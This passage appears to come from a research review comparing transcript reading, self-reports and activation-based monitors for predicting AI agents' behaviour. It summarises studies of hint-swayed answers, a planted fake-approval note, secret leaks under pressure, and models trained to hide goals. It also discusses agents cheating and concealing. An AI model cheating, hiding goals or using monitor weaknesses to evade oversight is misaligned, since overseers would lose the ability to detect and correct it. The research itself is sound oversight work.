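These failures are weak evidence about introspection, because a reader of the log could find the internet search or the attack on the evaluation software without the model's help. But the self-reports failed even though the models had access to the relevant facts, which is a reason to trust self-reports less when they describe internal states that no log can confirm.

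A model's admission that it cheated can be strong evidence even when its denials are weak evidence. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of its runs, admits it in 40% of those, and falsely admits to cheating in 1% of the others. An admission raises the probability that it cheated from 10% to 82%, while a denial lowers it only to 6%. A monitor of this agent should therefore investigate every admission.

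### Using self-reports

Self-reports are most useful for states that a monitor can check against something else.

| State | What to ask the agent | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context saturation | Which instructions and results are you working from? | Compare the answer with the full log, including text from before any compaction |
| Goal drift | What is your goal, and which option serves it best? | Compare the answer with the original instruction and the agent's recent choices |
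| Confusion | How confident are you in the finished answer? | Look up how often the agent was right at that level of confidence |
| Cheating | Did any action go outside the rules? | Read the tool calls |
| Concealment | Are you hiding anything? | Look for contradictions in the log, or test the behaviour directly |

The first two questions work partly as memory tests. An agent that can't repeat an instruction has probably lost track of it, whether or not it can introspect, but it may also ignore an instruction it can repeat. The question about concealment is the least useful, because an agent that is hiding something has the same reason to deny it when asked.

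The monitor should ask these questions in a copy of the session. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that follow-up questions improved monitoring when the monitor could also read the reasoning behind the answers. This method may also work less well if the model can reason without writing its reasoning down.

A monitor can test whether an agent's self-report adds information beyond the transcript by giving the same transcript and question to a different model. If the second model describes the agent's state as accurately as the agent does, the self-report adds nothing. This test requires cases where the right answer is known. A developer can create some by deleting an instruction from a copy's context or by training a harmless preference into a test version, and can then check whether the agent's reports reflect the change more accurately than the second model's do.

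## Whether internal access predicts behaviour better than the transcript

The comparison that tests an agent's self-report also works for activations. Researchers set the same prediction task with and without the model's internals and compare the scores:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{text and internals}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{text only}}$$

If a text reader predicts an agent's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.80, and access to activations raises this to 0.85, the gap is 0.05. Measured this way, privileged information has a size, but the size depends on who is reading the text. Gao gives the reason in one line:

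$$I(Y; A \mid O) = 0$$

If a model's activations are computed entirely from what an observer can see, they add no information to it, so a perfect reader who knew the model would predict its behaviour equally well without them. Activations may still help a real reader who lacks a hidden prompt or the model's weights, or who missed something in the text.

Whether a probe predicts behaviour better than a text reader can depend on which text reader is used. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, gave an agent a secret, such as a credential for releasing software, and a rule never to share it. A second agent on the same team then spent up to 20 rounds asking for it. The first agent, running on Qwen3-32B, often refused several times before giving in. Just before each reply, a linear probe predicted whether that reply would leak the secret. Its AUROC on new episodes was 0.98,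 compared with 0.75 for Jev, a commercial model that read the conversation without training on the task.

The probe scored 0.23 higher than Jev, but only 0.02 higher than a classifier that just counted words, which scored 0.96 after training on the same labelled examples as the probe. Most of the probe's lead over Jev therefore came from having examples to learn from. The new episodes used the same six scenarios as the training data, which may have inflated the scores of both trained detectors.

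### The original run and its near copies

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors that read the computation that produced an answer with monitors that read the same model's computation on a slightly different version of the transcript.

In the main task, a model read an anecdote from an online forum and judged whether its author was in the wrong, answering with a single letter. The user added a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The researchers also ran each case without the hint. They kept only cases where the model's answer agreed with the hint, and the monitor had to identify those where the model would have answered differently without it.

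The monitor was the same model with a few extra trained weights, which were switched on only after the exchange ended. It then answered "Would the answer have changed without the hint?", using everything the model had stored while processing the exchange. To check that such a monitor could read information missing from the text, the researchers added a random vector to the activations in some runs and subtracted it in others. The monitor learned to tell which they had done.

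They then made three altered versions of each transcript. The first was a paraphrase by another model. The second kept the exact words but put the whole exchange into a single user message. The third kept the words and the turns but added a system prompt explaining that the conversation was a replay. They trained a separate monitor on each version to predict what had happened in the original run. The table gives the AUROC of these monitors and of two simpler methods.

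| What the monitor used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcript | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reformatted transcript | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Transcript with added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased transcript | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Output probabilities of the two answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
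| The model's own answer, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Before rounding, the original transcript's AUROC was 0.004 to 0.014 higher than that of the best altered version. The smallest difference, for Gemma 4 12B, could be chance. The largest, for Qwen3-32B, matters more than its size suggests, because a monitor with an AUROC of 0.97 makes few ranking errors, and access to the original computation removed about a third of those that remained.

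Original access often gave a larger advantage in the 13% to 17% of test cases where the hint changed the model's answer under one wording of the anecdote but not the other. Every method did worse on these cases, but the original monitors had the highest average AUROC for all four models. The measure based on output probabilities scored up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The model was presumably close to undecided in many of these cases, so small details of the computation could change its answer.

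Oldfield and colleagues also tested an agent that reviewed proposed changes to a program. They planted a note saying that a human reviewer had already approved the change and telling the agent to accept it. The monitor had to judge whether an agent that accepted the change would have rejected it without the note. The larger models nearly always accepted or nearly always rejected, so the test covered only the two smaller ones. Monitors with original access scored 0.94 for Qwen3-14B and 0.80 for Gemma 4 12B, each about 0.01 above the best altered version. Output probabilities were almost useless for Qwen, at 0.56, but scored 0.82 for Gemma.

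In a further test on Qwen3-14B, monitors saw only the run without the hint and had to predict whether adding the hint would change the answer. Monitors with the original computation again did better, so their advantage didn't depend on seeing the model react to the hint.

In this study, a monitor with the model's weights could get nearly all the benefit from a second reading of the same text. The trained monitors all read activations, so the results don't show how well a monitor trained to read text would have done.

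### Replay in practice

Even the monitors in the original run used replayed activations. To test whether this shortcut mattered, Oldfield and colleagues trained other monitors on live activations from Qwen3-14B. Over five training runs, the two kinds of monitor performed almost identically.

The researchers kept the software versions and numerical precision fixed and processed one exchange at a time. The model wrote no reasoning and answered with its most likely letter, so no hidden text was missing from the transcript. A monitor on a busy commercial service rarely has all of these advantages.

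Raghav replayed longer material, re-running the saved prompts from every round through the open weights. The replay closely reproduced the agents' original replies. But Raghav also had the complete text, including the system prompts and, for the second model in the study, the private reasoning. Neither experiment tested replay with part of the context missing, as it is for most outside monitors.

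### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and sampled 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, picked out surprising behaviour, and tried to explain it by editing the prompt and rerunning the model.

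In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds the second, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 responses. Showing the function without the surrounding program made almost no difference. When the investigator renamed the two parameters `a` and `b`, only one response in 30 contained the error, which showed that the original names had misled the model.

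The researchers turned each experiment into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the rest. The false claims were plausible, since each described an edit that the investigator had thought worth trying. For Gemma, 1,294 claims remained after the researchers removed vague explanations, results they couldn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once.

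A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder, which Anthropic used to look for unspoken test awareness, describes activations in English. A sparse autoencoder lists the labelled features that are active at each token. The predictor could not change the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment.

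| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle as well | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder as well | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder as well | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools raised the AUROC of any predictor, and two clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same when the model under study was Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning. It also held when the researchers restored the claims they had filtered out. Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool and found nothing that helped.

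The predictors did use the tools. In one task, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Opus initially gave a probability of 0.56 to the correct prediction, that changing this default would stop the behaviour. It then read the autoencoder's descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers. Because xQc is one, Opus concluded that Gemma had recalled a well-known name, and lowered its estimate to 0.32.

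In another case, a description showed that Gemma associated a piece of code with a memorised but wrong explanation, and this led Opus to the right answer. Such gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The autoencoder made the predictor more likely to say that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

The descriptions often mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but almost never the connection between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by just 0.001.

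These tools can also suggest explanations for someone else to test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which natural-language autoencoders had helped explain odd behaviour, such as a model that answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. They described only the behaviour to two Claude models that predated the publication. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. So once somebody had noticed the behaviour, a good reader might have thought of these explanations without the activations.

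### Why auditing games come out differently

The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games on models trained to hide a goal or a secret. The hidden behaviour comes from training, so its cause may not appear in the transcript. An example is the model that steered customers towards the fictional company Bird Labs. If a customer had asked only about computer chips and a description of the model's activations mentioned Bird Labs, the name would stand out because nothing in the conversation explained it.

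Karvonen and colleagues describe investigators studying a model that kept a secret word by looking for concepts that were active at the start of its reply and absent from the conversation. This approach can't work for `randomNum`, where the words "max" and "min" are in the prompt and the difficulty is knowing that they matter more than everything around them.

This fits Gao's equation. Someone who reads the text without having the weights is missing what the model learned in training, and activations can reveal some of it. In the `randomNum` case the reader is missing much less, because other models have also learned what "max" and "min" usually mean.

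Even in auditing games, the advantage of internal access is uneven. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an automated investigator different tools and counted how often it identified a hidden behaviour. For one group of target models, success rose from 40.2% with the basic tools to an average of 46.9% with five white-box tools. For another group, it hardly changed. The investigator did best with black-box tools that came with extra support for using them. Success in these games may also overstate how well the tools would find a goal that had developed gradually, because narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations.

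### Whether descriptions say more than the input

A tool that puts activations into words can seem informative even if it mostly repeats the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Both insert activations from a target model into a second model, which answers a question about them. A typical question is what currency is used in a country mentioned in the target's input.

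Li and colleagues gave the second model the original text instead of the activations. With the text, average accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B was 64%, the same as with LIT and well above the 38% with Patchscopes. For Ministral 8B, the text gave better results than either method. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. On most tasks, the accuracy was close to LIT's. The activations contained the input, but these benchmarks couldn't show that they contained anything else useful.

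The researchers trained the target on biographies of invented people to test whether the methods could reveal information that only the target had learned. LIT gave the right country for 72% of people when the biographies matched what the names suggested, but for 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts so that the names were no guide. With made-up names and made-up facts, both methods scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the answers.

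In a later test, the researchers reversed the setup by teaching the second model about the invented people and leaving the target ignorant of them. Given the target's activations, the second model answered 12% to 50% of questions correctly, although a faithful description would have contained none of this knowledge. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, because the second model's training data had at most ten possible values for each fact. But a monitor that relied on such descriptions could mistake the second model's beliefs for the target's.

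These tests don't show that the missing facts were easy to read. In a related experiment, a linear probe on the target's activations identified the invented facts only 18% to 38% of the time. A monitor that could question the target could have got the facts from its answers, without using activations. The study also didn't include natural-language autoencoders, whose training checks each description against the activations.

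### From word choices to activations

An outside observer can estimate some of a model's internal structure. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) borrowed a method from psychology, where researchers study how people organise meanings by asking which words they associate. They gave eight open-weight models two tasks using 5,000 common nouns. In one, the model picked the two words most closely related to a noun from a list of 16 other nouns. In the other, it named any five words it associated with the noun.

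Two words, such as "dog" and "wolf", count as similar in a model's behaviour if the model pairs them with many of the same words. The researchers then checked whether word pairs that were similar in behaviour also had similar activations. The average correlation was 0.43 for the multiple-choice task and 0.18 for free association. Free answers vary across a huge vocabulary, which leaves few shared words to compare.

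However, the activations of other models were a much better guide, with a correlation of 0.74. Predictions of a model's internal similarities for new words, based on the other models and two standard language tools, explained 56.9% of the variation. Adding the model's own word choices, which took about 2.2 million queries per model, raised this to 58.7%. Most of what an outsider could learn about this part of a closed model is therefore available from open models, without querying the closed one.

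These results concern how each model arranges the meanings of common words, which is a lasting feature of the model. They don't show that word choices can reveal a temporary state such as confusion.

### An influence missing from the reasoning

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) partly reply to Karvonen and colleagues' result in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They argue that activations can complement written reasoning by showing how a prompt influenced it. They tested two small reasoning models on the same forum anecdotes. When a user suggested that an anecdote's author was in the wrong, accuracy fell from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma model. Yet a keyword search of 500 responses from each model found mentions of the suggestion in 113 of DeepSeek's and only four of Gemma's.

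To isolate the suggestion's effect, the researchers ran a finished response through the model twice, once after the prompt with the suggestion and once after the prompt without it. Because the response was the same both times, any difference in the model's next-token probabilities came from the suggestion. They then trained a small network to edit the activations halfway through the model so that the probabilities under one prompt matched those under the other. The edits that mattered most were often at spaces, line breaks and punctuation, or in the wording of the question.

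Finally, they swapped the model's real activations at those positions between the two runs. This removed 16.2% of the difference in probabilities for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. The effect was roughly two to eight times that of swaps at random positions, depending on the positions chosen. The activations at these unremarkable tokens therefore carried some of the suggestion's influence, though more than 80% of the difference remained.

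The method runs the model with and without a known suggestion, and comparing the output probabilities is enough to show whether the suggestion mattered. The activations also show where its influence travelled, including through a line break, where a reader of the text would be unlikely to look. The study didn't test whether this helps predict what the model will do, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the three tools added nothing.

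### Better tools, harder tasks and longer runs

One defence of internal access is that the tools are immature. Karvonen and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation and suggest training the tools on their claims. None of the three tools had been trained on that task, whereas Oldfield and colleagues' successful monitors were trained on thousands of labelled examples.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour may not give it an advantage over another model trained on the same data, though. In another experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 24,000 labelled claims about its own behaviour, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. If either model could draw on privileged information about itself, it should have predicted its own behaviour better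 than the other model did. An earlier study had found a self-prediction advantage for the same two models on a narrower task, judging whether a hint had changed an answer, and the researchers don't know why the results differ.

A stronger objection is that the tasks may not require access to the model's internals. Every claim about an edit concerned a cause in the prompt, so anyone able to query the model could have tested it directly. Karvonen and colleagues reply that an evaluation needs known answers, and that failure on questions people can check is a bad sign for questions they can't, such as whether unspoken test awareness changed a model's behaviour. The failures are reasonable evidence against trusting the tools' explanations of cause and effect, but weaker evidence against using them to find hidden goals, where an investigator may only need to notice a concept that doesn't belong.

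The transcript-only predictor also had an advantage that may not last. Opus 4.8 read transcripts from models with 8 and 27 billion parameters, and it could presumably interpret them better than the models that wrote them could. For the most capable agents, no stronger model would be available to read the transcripts.

The comparison has hardly been tested on long agent runs. Most prompts in Karvonen and colleagues' study were at most 8,000 characters long, and Oldfield and colleagues' agent made one tool call before answering with a letter. Longer runs could favour either method, because language models that read transcripts get worse as the text grows, but a probe also has to combine readings from many more tokens.

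Raghav's 20-round episodes come closest to a real agent at work, and in them the probe's warning came late. The probe was very good at identifying the reply that would leak the secret, but only modestly accurate at predicting whether a leak would come in the current round or the next, and weak at predicting whether the agent would ever leak it. It also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed, so it was detecting imminent disclosure more than imminent rule-breaking.
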